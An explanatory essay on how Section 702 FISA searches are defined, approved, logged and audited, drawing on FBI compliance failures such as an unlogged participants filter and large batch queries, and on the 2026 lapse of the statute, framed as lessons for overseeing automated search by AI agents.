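# What surveillance search violations teach about overseeing automated search

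## How searches of Section 702 data work and who checks them

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) was a United States law, in force from 2008 to June 2026, that let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The agencies keep what they collect in large databases, which their staff search by name, phone number, email address or keyword. The databases also contain Americans' messages. Between 2019 and 2021, government auditors identified tens of thousands of searches by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) that broke the rules, many of them searches for Americans, according to *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. The court opinions and audits from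 those years give an unusually detailed public account of how rules for searching private data break down and how officials repaired them. That account is also relevant to the newer problem of supervising AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps by themselves and can search email, files and databases as they go.

### What the agencies collect

Section 702 lets the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, jointly target people who are not "U.S. persons" and whom the government reasonably believes to be outside the country. A U.S. person is a citizen, a lawful permanent resident or an American organization. Each target must be likely to have information in one of a few approved categories. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702*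 (2026) lists these as terrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and, most recently, the international drug trade. The government then directs American communications companies to help it acquire the target's messages.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), a special court that hears government surveillance requests, reviews the programme once a year, but no judge reviews the choice of a particular target. The government files a certification with its procedures for choosing targets, handling the data it collects and searching that data. The court checks these procedures against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, and either orders the government to fix them or approves them for up to a year. This programme approval is a judgment on the rules, made before anyone knows which searches staff will run under them.

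Americans' messages enter the store when Americans communicate with targeted foreigners. If a targeted foreigner emails someone in Chicago, the agencies get the email through what lawyers call incidental collection. The statute forbids targeting Americans, using a foreigner as a pretext for reaching a known person inside the United States, or deliberately acquiring messages that the government knows to be wholly domestic. These rules still allow the agencies to collect the Chicago email. The FISC has inferred from the scale of the programme that "large amounts of private U.S.-person information are likely to be acquired", in an opinion that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises.

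The National Security Agency (NSA), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Counterterrorism Center and the FBI all hold this material in raw, or "unminimized", form, meaning that nobody has yet applied the procedures that remove or restrict information about Americans. The FBI may receive material only on targets relevant to an open, full national security investigation, which made up 3.67 percent of all targets in 2024 and about 3 percent in 2025. Most of the dispute over searches still concerns the FBI, because it is also a police force. A message that an NSA analyst reads for clues about a foreign government could lead an FBI agent to open a criminal case against the American who wrote it.

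### What a search is, and the standard it must meet

The government calls a search of this data a query. The FBI's *Querying Procedures Used by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2024) define a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve the raw contents of Section 702 communications, or data about them such as who contacted whom, from an FBI system. Sorting results that a search has already returned is not a query, and the Justice Department has had to brief the court on whether using a filter tool in the FBI's main database is one.

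A U.S. person query is one whose search term is reasonably likely to identify a specific U.S. person, alone or in combination with other information. The term "Ford Crown Victoria" does not identify anyone by itself, but it might with a licence plate number added. Agents often do not know a person's nationality, so the procedures include presumptions. Unless there is reason to think otherwise, someone known to be in the United States counts as a U.S. person, and someone abroad or in an unknown location counts as a foreigner. An American travelling overseas can therefore be presumed foreign and receive less protection.

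Every search of the raw data, for an American or a foreigner, has to meet the query standard, which has three parts:

1. The person searching must have the purpose of retrieving foreign intelligence information.
2. That person must have a specific factual basis to believe that the search is reasonably likely to retrieve it.
3. The search must be reasonably tailored, so that it does not pull in other information unnecessarily.

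"Foreign intelligence information" is a legal term for information that relates to protecting the country against various national security harms, and for information about foreign powers that bears on national security or foreign affairs. Information about a U.S. person qualifies only if it is necessary to those purposes, not just related to them.

In an invented example of a search that passes, the FBI has an open investigation of a foreign intelligence officer, who is a lawful Section 702 target. Records show that the officer has exchanged emails with an engineer in Ohio. To learn what the officer wants, an agent searches for the engineer's exact email address and uses a limiter, a setting that confines the search to one case file or date range. The purpose is foreign intelligence, the known contact is a specific fact that makes a result likely, and the exact address and limiter keep the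 search narrow.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General lists FBI searches for people suspected of taking part in the breach of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 among those that failed the standard because they lacked a specific factual basis. At that time FBI staff could also search for evidence of a crime, but they had no adequate grounds to expect these searches to return either that or foreign intelligence. The suspects may well have committed serious crimes, but the standard requires a reason to expect that their names will turn up in the messages of foreign intelligence targets, and suspicion of a crime in Washington does not provide one. Most of the difficulty in applying the standard lies in this middle part.

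### One search from start to finish

Suppose the agent in the Ohio case works in a field office under the 2024 rules. If the agent has not passed that year's training, the FBI withdraws the agent's access to the raw data.

In practice, an agent gets approval before searching. The agent sends a form stating the search term and the reason for the search to the field office's lawyer or, at headquarters, to a lawyer in the national security law branch. The statute allows a supervisor to approve the search, but the FBI lets only attorneys do so. An approval lasts at most 180 days.

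The agent then opens the FBI's search system, which excludes Section 702 data unless the agent chooses to include it. Before 2021 the system included the data by default, and many violations came from staff who did not know they were searching intercepted messages. Next the agent labels the search term as identifying a U.S. person, a presumed U.S. person or neither. The agent must also state whether the term falls in a sensitive category and what the search is for. If the engineer were a political candidate or a journalist, the FBI's Deputy Director would have to approve the search. If the agent answers that the only purpose is to find evidence of a crime, the system blocks the search.

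Once the label is set, the agent must type the facts that justify the search and enter the approving lawyer's name and the date of approval before the search will run. Staff have had to write the reason before searching since September 2023. Until then, they could search first and explain before opening the results, and some had found ways to read the results without explaining.

For each search, the FBI must record the term, the date, the user, the written reason and the approval in a form that auditors can use, and it must keep the record of the term for at least five years. Each week the FBI sends logs of these searches to the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD), whose lawyers cannot access the FBI's search systems directly. The lawyers judge whether each U.S. person query met the rules, and if a log lacks enough detail, they ask the agent for more. The FBI's own auditors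 review the same searches. If NSD finds a violation, it consults the FBI's national security lawyers and then notifies the FISC in writing.

An agent may skip the approval if they reasonably believe that a search could help avert a threat to life or serious injury. The query standard itself does not apply to certain housekeeping searches, such as those for system maintenance, staff training or marking spam.

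Nearly all of these protections depend on one label that the agent chooses. If the agent wrongly labels the engineer's address as not belonging to a U.S. person, the system requires no written reason or lawyer's approval, and the search is left out of the group that NSD reviews in full. Auditors call this error an undermark. NSD looks for undermarks by sampling the searches that staff labelled as foreign.

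### The overseers and the duty to report

The FISC has the most direct power of any overseer because it can refuse the yearly approval. But it does not look for improper searches itself. It learns of them largely through Rule 13(b) of its rules of procedure, which requires the government to disclose any instance it discovers of noncompliance with the court's approvals or with the law. NSD makes these disclosures and also argues for the programme before the court on the government's behalf.

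In October 2018, after considering the violations reported to it, the court found that the FBI's search procedures, as its staff carried them out, satisfied neither the statute nor the Fourth Amendment. It noted that the other three agencies already required staff to explain U.S. person queries in writing. The FBI began requiring written reasons the following year, at first letting staff choose from a menu of ready-made justifications. In 2021 the court questioned whether choosing from a menu amounted to a statement of facts, and the FBI replaced the menu with free text.

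Rule 13(b) covers only what the government "discovers", so it can be no better than the auditing behind it. In 2023 the court called the FBI's recent results encouraging, but added that NSD could examine only a fraction of the searches, so serious violations might have gone undetected.

The Attorney General authorised the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing in 2020 in response to the earlier failures. The office audits U.S. person queries alongside NSD and checks compliance with some internal record-keeping rules that NSD does not cover. It has never been fully staffed. In March 2025 the FBI told its employees that the office would become part of another division, and its head resigned the next month.

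The Justice Department's inspector general, who is outside the FBI, has published two reviews of Section 702, in 2012 and 2025, both ordered by Congress. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that weighs counterterrorism measures against privacy, reported on the programme in 2014, 2023 and April 2026. The 2026 report is a staff report because the Board lacked the quorum to vote on it. Congress receives compliance reports twice a year, and the FBI must promptly tell congressional leaders, and normally the member concerned, when it searches for a member's name. Because Congress gave the law an expiry date, it has had to revisit the programme every few years.

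These bodies are not fully independent of one another. For its 2025 review, the inspector general's office relied on NSD's legal judgments rather than examining individual searches. NSD works from logs that the FBI generates. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board cites the inspector general and the court to support its view that compliance is now high. Their agreement is some evidence of compliance, but much of it rests on the same NSD reviews.

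### The law from 2008 to December 2026

Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008 and renewed it in 2012 without substantive change. The 2018 renewal was the first to require separate, court-approved search procedures and a record of every U.S. person search term.

The next renewal, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), took effect on 20 April 2024. It wrote several existing FBI rules into statute: excluding Section 702 data from searches by default, requiring a written reason, annual training, special approval for sensitive searches and batch jobs (many terms run in one action), and escalating penalties for staff who break the rules. It added a requirement for prior approval of every U.S. person query, barred political appointees from approving sensitive or batch searches, and banned searches solely for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions. It also required the Justice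 Department to audit every U.S. person query within 180 days. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* explains that the act also widened the programme by adding the international drug trade to the definition of foreign intelligence.

The audit requirement was due to end by 20 April 2026, or earlier if the Attorney General certified that the FBI had its own auditing process in place. The FBI's 2024 procedures separately provide for NSD and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to review U.S. person queries, and set no end date for those reviews.

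Congress failed to renew the statute in June 2026. A procedural vote in the Senate failed on 5 June, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). Six days later the House did not pass a short-term extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and on 12 June the statute's sunset clause repealed it. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) attributes the collapse of Democratic support to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily.

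Surveillance continued after the statute ended because of a transition rule. Any order, authorization or directive already issued under Section 702 stays in effect until its own expiry date, and lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the FISC gave its yearly approval in March 2026. Collection may therefore continue until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) adds that the old law still governs those orders and the court still oversees them, so the limits on searching should last as long as the collection does. The transition rule also preserves companies' obligations and legal immunity, although some commentators have suggested that companies might now refuse to cooperate. In 2008 the court held, under a similar rule for an earlier expired law, that it could still hear a government request to compel a company. The March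 2026 order was still unpublished in late June, so outsiders could not check whether the search rules it approved differ from those of 2024.

Congress had not renewed the law by 7 December 2026. In November, Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) described a plan to attach renewal to the annual defense bill before the newly elected Congress takes office. Common Dreams' *Lawmakers Warn Against Warrantless Spying Powers Attached to Any Must-Pass Bills* (2026) reports that dozens of House members from both parties have urged their leaders to keep renewal out of must-pass bills and hold a separate vote, so that Congress could consider reforms. The most contested reform is a warrant requirement for U.S. person queries. If nothing passes by 17 March, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target, and to get one it must show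 probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

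## What counts as a search

The FBI's search system prompts an agent for a label, a written reason and a lawyer's approval only when it registers a query. Registration also logs the query for auditors and adds it to the yearly count of U.S. person queries that the government publishes. An agent who reaches an American's messages through a function that the software does not treat as a query skips all of this, perhaps without knowing it. The FBI's main database had such a function until early 2025. In March 2026, according to newspaper reports, the FISC objected to similar tools at several agencies in a ruling that the government has kept secret.

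### Two definitions

Congress and the FBI define a query in slightly different words. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General quotes both definitions, which run as follows, piece by piece:

| Element | Statute | FBI procedures |
|---|---|---|
| The act | "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" | "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" |
| What comes back | "unminimized contents or noncontents" | "the unminimized contents or noncontents (including metadata)" |
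| Where it sits | "located in electronic and data storage systems" | "located in an FBI system" |
| Whose data | "of communications of or concerning United States persons" | "of section 702-acquired information" |
| How the agency got it | "obtained through acquisitions authorized under" Section 702 | the same, through the words "section 702-acquired" |

"Noncontents" are data about a message. The statute's definition of a query covers only communications of or about Americans. The FBI's definition covers everything the programme collects, so a search that returns only foreigners' messages is still a query under the FBI's rules.

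The dispute is about the nine words that open both definitions. Neither definition requires anyone to type anything, so an email address that a user picks from a menu or that a program supplies could be a "term". It is also unclear under both definitions whether a user "retrieves" a message that an earlier search had already returned. The exception for sorting covers easy cases such as putting results in date order, but it is less clear whether a tool that hides everything except one person's messages is sorting or searching.

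### The participants filter

The FBI runs the vast majority of its Section 702 queries in a database that the inspector general calls System 1. The database's advanced filter let users choose an FBI case file, or a single targeted phone number or email address, from a drop-down menu or with a search bar. Users then saw a list of "participants", the people in contact with the target, and could pick one to read that person's communications. At least in the drop-down version, the list also showed how often each participant appeared in the results, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025).

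Some participants could be Americans. A user who picked one did not have to label the person, write a reason or get approval, because the FBI had never considered the filter a way to run queries.

NSD's lawyers cannot log in to System 1, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it during field office reviews and training visits, where they have occasionally identified functions that lead to violations. They became aware of the participants filter in about August 2024. They could not have learned of it from the logs, because the filter left no entries.

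NSD promptly told the FISC, which mentioned the filter in a footnote to its opinion of 17 September 2024 and ordered the government to report whether the tool involved querying. The lawyers watched the filter in operation and consulted the FBI's technical and legal staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). In a notice of 7 February 2025, they told the court that picking a participant ran a query on the raw data, with the participant's account as the search term, rather than just sorting the results of an earlier search.

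That conclusion made every past use a possible violation, and nobody could check them because System 1 had not recorded when staff used the filter or whom they picked. NSD instead inferred that if a user's original search complied, "most, but not necessarily all" of the filter searches that followed probably met the query standard too, because each was narrower than the search it started from. This inference doesn't apply to the other rules. NSD thought some of the searches were probably for Americans, and those would have lacked the required approval, written reason and record. It found no sign of searches for people in sensitive categories or searches purely for evidence of a crime, but could not rule them out.

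The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 at NSD's direction. On 10 March it promised to notify the court if it decided to switch the filter back on, and to explain how the tool would comply. On 18 March the FISC approved the government's procedures for another year. The judge described NSD's conclusion without disputing it, and noted that NSD had no historical data and that the FBI had switched the filter off. The opinion contains no separate legal analysis of the filter, and none of the reporting duties in the public parts of the order concerns it.

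The FBI then rebuilt the tool so that picking a participant registers as a query and brings up the usual prompts. NSD reviewed the new version later in 2025 and found it consistent with the rules. The FBI turned the tool back on, and NSD informed the court. The repair seems to have been straightforward once someone noticed the problem. The inspector general's account does not include the date the filter first came into use, so it is unclear when the unrecorded searches began.

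### Searches that software runs by itself

The same March 2025 opinion deals with two cases in which the doubtful search did not come from a person at a keyboard.

An FBI system had standing alerts that automatically marked messages, for example as empty. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court said that running these alerts potentially involved queries. The FBI must normally delete unreviewed raw data after about five years, but its deletion software could treat any marked item as reviewed. One alert sometimes marked items as empty when they still held Section 702 information. The FBI had deactivated that alert by October 2024, but could not work out how much data it had kept too long because it could not tell which markings the alerts had made. The judge thought the intrusion was probably small.

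The NSA case was harder. One of its systems let analysts search Section 702 data using identifiers the agency was already surveilling under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that governs intelligence collection outside FISA. Everybody agreed that these searches were queries, but analysts could run them without confirming that each one met the NSA's query standard. The executive order also defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does. When the court asked whether the NSA could suspend the practice, the government answered that doing so would "significantly degrade" the agency's reporting. It later argued that internal policies keep the NSA within FISA's definition in practice. The judge did not think the government had fully supported this claim and ordered it to report by 1 May 2025 on whether an American's identifier could become a search term in this way.

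In both cases the software ran searches, or helped to run them, based on a judgment that someone had made earlier for another purpose. Logging alone would not fix this. A log of the NSA searches would show which identifiers were used, but there might be no new reason for using them to record.

### The ruling of 17 March 2026

The next yearly review went worse for the government, though public documents give only the basic facts about it. In April 2026 Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the Director of National Intelligence and the acting Attorney General about a classified FISC opinion and order dated 17 March 2026. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Sen. Ron Wyden's office, reproduces the letter. Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the committee,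 told the Senate on 16 April that the court had found "major compliance problems" that bear directly on Americans' constitutional rights, according to the Congressional Record (2026). He has long campaigned to restrict the programme, so this is an advocate's description, though other senators can check it against the classified text.

The most useful document is a set of unclassified talking points that the news site Nextgov/FCW obtained and quoted in *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse*. They describe a finding that the government's approach to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies", and a deadline of 16 April for the White House to appeal or correct the problem. That is thirty days after the ruling, the same time Section 702 gives the government to correct procedures that the court finds deficient. The match suggests that the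 judge used the court's formal power to require corrections, which would make the finding more serious than the cautious wording implies.

All the information about the tools comes from journalists and their unnamed sources. The New York Times broke the story on 9 April, and other outlets have relayed it. The judge reportedly objected to filters that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies use to sift raw data, and ordered the agencies to re-engineer them. The judge reportedly reasoned that narrowing the results of a search for a foreign target to one American's communications turns it into a U.S. person query, which is subject to stricter rules. Nextgov/FCW confirmed through its own source that the judge had raised concerns about filters, but not the re-engineering order or the reasoning. A Daily Caller News Foundation summary of the Times report makes a stronger claim, that the judge barred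 the FBI, CIA and NSA from using filters that single out specific people in contact with foreigners.

It is also unclear which FBI tool the judge had in mind. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that wants a warrant requirement for these searches, writes in *FISA Section 702* (2026) that the FBI had been using a second, similar filter, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. It relied on reporting by the Times and the Washington Post. VPNLab.io's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026) relays a WIRED report that the filters worked without the approvals, written justifications or records that the law requires. The inspector general, by contrast, describes a rebuilt participants filter that logs its searches and prompts the user. If WIRED and the inspector general are both right, the court objected to a tool other than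 the rebuilt filter.

Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026) reported in April, citing one anonymous source, that the Justice Department was appealing at least part of the ruling. Such appeals go to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which also works largely in secret. No outcome had become public by early December 2026, so outsiders do not know whether the appeal is still pending or whether the agencies have changed their filters.

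### The fight over publication

The Cotton–Warner letter asked the administration to release the opinion by 15 May, before the Senate debated renewal, but the administration did not do so. Wyden (2026) wrote to colleagues on 3 June that the opinion described "serious abuses", and offered senators a classified summary to read before they voted. The statute lapsed nine days later.

Baratta (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the government must by law review significant FISC opinions for declassification and publish them within 180 days, which in this case meant by 13 September. A year earlier the government had narrowly met the deadline, releasing the opinion of 18 March 2025 on 12 September, after 178 days. This time it missed the deadline. In October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November,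 along with the names of the officials responsible.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington group, sued ODNI on 24 November in the federal district court for the District of Columbia. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the complaint, which concerns a single opinion. EPIC requested the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 October. ODNI agreed on 15 October to handle the request quickly, but then did not answer two reminders.

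Wyden has also warned about a secret interpretation of Section 702 that several administrations have relied on. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that this warning concerns a different classified opinion from the March ruling, though some coverage has confused the two. Publishing the March ruling would therefore not settle every question about how the government reads the law. But it would let the public see what currently counts as a search, since the surveillance now rests on the order that came with the ruling.

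### One American among 400 correspondents

Suppose an analyst searches for the email address of a foreign target. The government has already judged the target likely to have foreign intelligence, so the search meets the standard and needs no lawyer's approval. It returns the target's mail with 400 correspondents. The analyst notices an American's name on the list and clicks on it, and the screen now shows only the messages between the American and the target.

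On one view, the click only narrows lawful results. The analyst was already entitled to read every message on the screen, so the American loses no further privacy. The filter may even protect the other 399 correspondents, some of whom could also be Americans, because the analyst no longer has to read their messages to find one exchange. Requiring a form for clicking but not for scrolling gives analysts a reason to scroll instead.

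One reason to call the click a new search is that the facts that justified the first search were about the target. The analyst may have had none about the American, and the query standard requires a reason to expect that this particular term will turn up foreign intelligence. Without the filter, the analyst would probably not have read the American's messages. If each correspondent exchanged 20 messages with the target, the first search returned 8,000. The analyst could also have reached the American's 20 by typing the American's address into the search box and limiting the search to the target's case file. That is plainly a U.S. person query, subject to the extra checks, and it is hard to see why a click that produces the same screen should require less.

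In February 2025 a federal district court held that searching this data with a U.S. person term requires a warrant unless an established exception applies. It was the first court to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, and the case is on appeal. If the click is a U.S. person query, the same reasoning would seem to apply to it.

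The second view fits the wording of the definition better, at least for a tool like the participants filter, which ran the person's account as a term against the raw data. Narrowness is better treated as one reason a search may be justified, which is roughly how NSD used it. It doesn't show that no search took place, because every query narrows a larger body of data that the agency lawfully holds. The filter could also start from a whole case file, and the targets in one file might have thousands of correspondents between them. The larger the first set of results, the weaker the claim that the analyst had in effect already seen any one person's mail.

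NSD's 2025 test was technical, which leaves a gap. Engineers could build a tool that loads all of the target's mail onto the analyst's screen and hides 399 correspondents there, without running anything further against the database. NSD's reasoning might not cover that tool, although the analyst would read the same 20 messages. The reasoning that the Times attributes to the 2026 ruling would cover it, because it depends on whose communications the analyst ends up with. That approach is harder to apply when an analyst sorts the mail by sender and scrolls down to the American's name without running a query. Any definition will probably leave some manual route open. A workable test might be whether the user singles out a person and the software then returns only that person's messages, since the software can record when that happens.

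### What unlogged searches do to the numbers

The FBI reported 5,518 U.S. person queries for the year to November 2024, down from 57,094 the year before. The count excludes searches that staff ran through the participants filter, which was in use for at least part of that year. The Brennan Center for Justice concludes that the true number is unknown and probably unknowable.

Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees searched Section 702 data in the year from April 2024, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. If, hypothetically, each of them had picked one American a month from a participants list, they would have run between 18,000 and 30,000 unrecorded searches, three to five times the published figure. The real number could equally have been a few hundred. The long-term decline is more reliable than the 2024 total, because the steepest fall came in late 2021, after the FBI stopped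 including Section 702 data in searches by default and began requiring approval for large batch jobs.

Compliance rates leave out unlogged searches. A published rate, such as the 98.6 percent often quoted for the FBI, is a share of the queries that reviewers examined, and reviewers work from the logs. By mid-March 2025, NSD had reported to the court on 4,732 searches that staff themselves had labelled as U.S. person or presumed U.S. person queries, and had found that only 31 of them, 0.66 percent, failed the query standard. Suppose that staff had also run 4,732 unlogged searches for Americans through the filter. If NSD's inference is right and most of those had a proper basis, the failure rate on the query standard might hardly change. But none of the extra searches would have had a written reason or a lawyer's approval, so at least half of the combined total would have broken the rules requiring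 them.

The Brennan Center calls the filter an evasion of the 2024 law. The inspector general's account is more consistent with a mistake, since the FBI had not thought of the tool as running queries and NSD found no deliberate misuse. The effect on the statistics is the same either way. The inspector general warns that all the query counts are approximations, partly because a later FISC decision can change which past actions count as violations. If newspapers have reported the 2026 ruling accurately, it may have changed which actions count as violations in the 2025 figures for the FBI, the NSA and the CIA.

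## Batch searches run on a single justification

An FBI agent with a list of names can search the Section 702 data for all of them in one batch job, usually with a single reason. If that reason is bad, every search that depends on it is improper. A few employees made mistakes of this kind from 2017 onwards, and their batches produced many of the violations in the public record.

### How one decision becomes thousands of violations

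Suppose an analyst wants to know whether anyone on a laboratory's visitor list has been in touch with a foreign spy, and the list has 5,000 email addresses. To search for just one address, the analyst would have to consider what suggests that this person's messages contain foreign intelligence. In a batch job, the analyst can consider the list as a whole instead. The software still runs and logs each address as a separate query, so one judgment about the list produces 5,000 searches.

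The FBI's systems made this mistake easy to make. Staff could run a single search across both intercepted communications and ordinary FBI records, and the FBI encouraged them to make maximal use of such searches from the earliest stage of an inquiry, according to *The FISA Court's Section 702 Opinions, Part II*, a Just Security commentary on the court's opinion of 18 October 2018. In 2017 the FBI ran 3.1 million queries on one system alone. An employee who only meant to check a list of people against case files could end up searching private messages for everyone on it.

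Batches also make violation statistics hard to interpret. If a field office runs 10,000 proper searches one at a time and one analyst then runs a bad batch of 10,000 terms, half of the office's queries have broken the rules, although only one decision in 10,001 was wrong. The government and the court disagreed in 2018 partly because they were counting different things. The U.S. government's *FISCR U.S. Opening Brief* (2018), filed with the appeal court that reviews FISC decisions, argued that improper queries were rare and that a handful of employees had run the batches that troubled the judge, James Boasberg. He was more concerned with how many Americans those employees had searched for. The number of bad decisions matters for choosing a remedy, because a single check on each large batch could prevent thousands of violations. The FBI added such a check in 2021, requiring a lawyer's approval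 for batches of 100 terms or more.

### The incidents

In March 2017, FBI staff ran the largest batch in the 2018 opinion, more than 70,000 identifiers associated with people who had access to FBI buildings and systems. The FBI's Office of General Counsel had advised against it. A Wall Street Journal reporter quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation (2019) tied the batch to a security review, so the FBI was searching for information about its own employees, among others. The court's outside advisers wrote in their *FISCR Brief of Amici Curiae* (2019) that the staff admittedly had no reasonable belief that the search would return foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

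In December 2017 the FBI ran more than 6,800 U.S. person queries in one day, using Social Security numbers. Between 7 and 11 December, an FBI official improperly reviewed intercepted material returned by another 1,600 such queries.

The 2018 opinion also describes a run of searches on about 57,000 identifiers. It appears to be one of two sets of queries that the government reported in February and April 2018 and had still not judged by a court hearing that September. Staff had not recorded their reasons when they ran the searches, so government lawyers had to ask for them months later. The set reported in April involved communications collected under other parts of FISA, to which the FBI applied a similar standard.

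In August 2019 the FBI ran a batch of about 16,000 terms, which yielded seven leads.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described several more cases in its opinion of 21 April 2022. In June 2020 FBI staff searched for 133 people arrested during that summer's protests and civil unrest to find out whether the government held any terrorism-related information about them. The staff knew of no specific link between the arrestees and terrorism, and the searches failed the standard. An analyst also ran more than 23,000 queries looking for foreign influence in the January 2021 breach of the Capitol, with no sign that any of the search terms were connected to such influence.

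The same opinion describes a batch search of more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst justified it by saying that the campaign was a target of foreign influence. NSD reviewed the batch and concluded that only eight of the identifiers had strong enough ties to foreign influence activities to meet the standard. The analyst may well have been right about the campaign, but that gave no grounds to expect foreign intelligence in a donor's messages.

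### Whether each term must qualify

Under the FBI's rules in 2018, staff needed a reasonable expectation that "each query" would turn up either foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The government treated a batch as a collection of individual queries, and argued that the collection could meet this standard even if no single query in it would have done so alone. A lawyer could also argue that a batch is one query and needs to succeed only once, because the definition of a query covers the use of "one or more terms".

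The U.S. government used the term "categorical batch query" for any search, regardless of the number of terms, that relies on a shared justification for terms belonging to more than one person, without assessing each one. Its example was a tip that an employee with access to a defense contractor's sensitive technology plans to sell it to a hostile government. The contractor gives the FBI a list of the 100 employees who have access. The government argued that the FBI could search for all 100 because it had a reasonable basis to expect that the searches would return foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

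This example supports the government's side well. The tip is specific, the harm would be serious, and access to the technology is a relevant reason to be on the list. If each name had to qualify separately, the FBI could not use its intercepted messages to find the spy until it had other evidence of who the spy was.

As a safeguard, the government also proposed requiring an FBI lawyer to approve a categorical batch in writing before staff read the contents of any messages it returned. Staff would not need approval if the people on the list were lawful surveillance targets, subjects of an open investigation, or in contact with either. The government added that other rules already limited what staff could do with the messages they found.

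The amici thought the proposal would fail in practice. The rules defined "categorical" only by contrast with searches based on "individualized assessments", and the same fact can often support either label. If the FBI searches for everyone who lives near the site of a terrorist attack, it could be described as assessing each person's address or as applying one category to them all. An agent who was unsure, or who wanted to avoid a lawyer, could call the batch individualized. Other agents might drop searches they could have justified. Even if everyone followed the rule, staff could still run any batch and look at data about the messages, such as who had contacted whom, before asking a lawyer.

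Their broader objection was that if a batch passes whenever it is likely to return something, the FBI could search for every American on the ground that at least one of them has probably exchanged messages of intelligence value. An agent with a weak case would also have a reason to lengthen the list. Just Security compares this theory to the one behind the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The law then allowed the government to obtain only records "relevant" to an investigation, and the FISC accepted that nearly everyone's records qualified because some relevant ones were among them. A federal appeals court rejected that reading, and Congress changed the law in 2015.

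Boasberg was sceptical of the government's theory. He thought that an aggregated search might be reasonable in the abstract, but wrote that it was "by no means obvious" how a justification for a whole group could satisfy a rule about "each query". His ruling against the FBI's procedures rested mainly on its record of improper searches, and he called the constitutional issue a close one. Benger, Chertoff and colleagues (2019), in *Summary*, note that he considered the exceptions to lawyer approval too generous. Boasberg described the proposal as a constructive step but preferred a remedy suggested by the amici, which would require staff to write down why a U.S. person query was likely to succeed before reading the contents of what it returned.

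The government appealed, and on 12 July 2019 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review upheld the ruling on a different point, that the FBI must record which search terms identify Americans. The court called the written reason a "modest measure" that would ease the worst concerns. But it declined to decide whether the FBI's pattern of unjustified searches made the procedures unlawful, so it never settled how the standard applies to a batch.

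The FBI stopped opposing written reasons a month later. In the Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Submission of Amendments to DNI/AG 702(h) Certifications* (2019), the department's lawyers adopted the amici's remedy and deleted the categorical batch provision, which they said the new safeguard made unnecessary. The deletion also removed the requirement for a lawyer's approval. Georgetown Law records that the FISC approved the new procedures on 4 September 2019. According to Just Security, the court's opinion did not mention batches.

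Just Security predicted that written reasons would not help agents who misunderstood the standard, because they would write down the misunderstanding. The donor batch partly supports this prediction, since the analyst could state a reason but it was the wrong kind. NSD's review of the batch also suggests how the government now answers the question the courts left open. Its lawyers judged each identifier separately, found that eight met the standard, and counted the rest as violations.

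### One foreign agent among 1,000 employees

Suppose the FBI learns from a reliable source that exactly one of a company's 1,000 employees is a foreign agent. The agent reports by email to one of the many foreigners whose messages the FBI holds, but the FBI does not know which foreigner. It has every employee's email address.

A batch search for all of them is almost sure to return the agent's reports. Each address alone has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, because the FBI knows nothing about any of these people except where they work. The search is lawful if the batch as a whole has to meet the standard, but if each term has to meet it, all 1,000 searches fail, including the one for the agent.

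This example favors the batch theory because the FBI knows there is an agent to find. Suppose instead that a list has no tip behind it, and each address has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of turning up foreign intelligence by luck. The chance that *n* addresses return at least one useful message is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 10 percent for 100 addresses, 63 percent for 1,000 and 95 percent for 3,000. For a list the size of the March 2017 batch, success is practically certain. Under a test that looks only at the batch as a whole, an FBI agent could make any search lawful by adding names, which seems a decisive objection to the test.

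The share of terms with some value is a better guide, because adding names at random does not raise it:

| Batch | Terms | Terms of value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor in the government's example | 100 | 1 | 1 percent |
| Invented company | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 percent |
| August 2019 batch | about 16,000 | 7 (leads found afterwards) | 0.04 percent |
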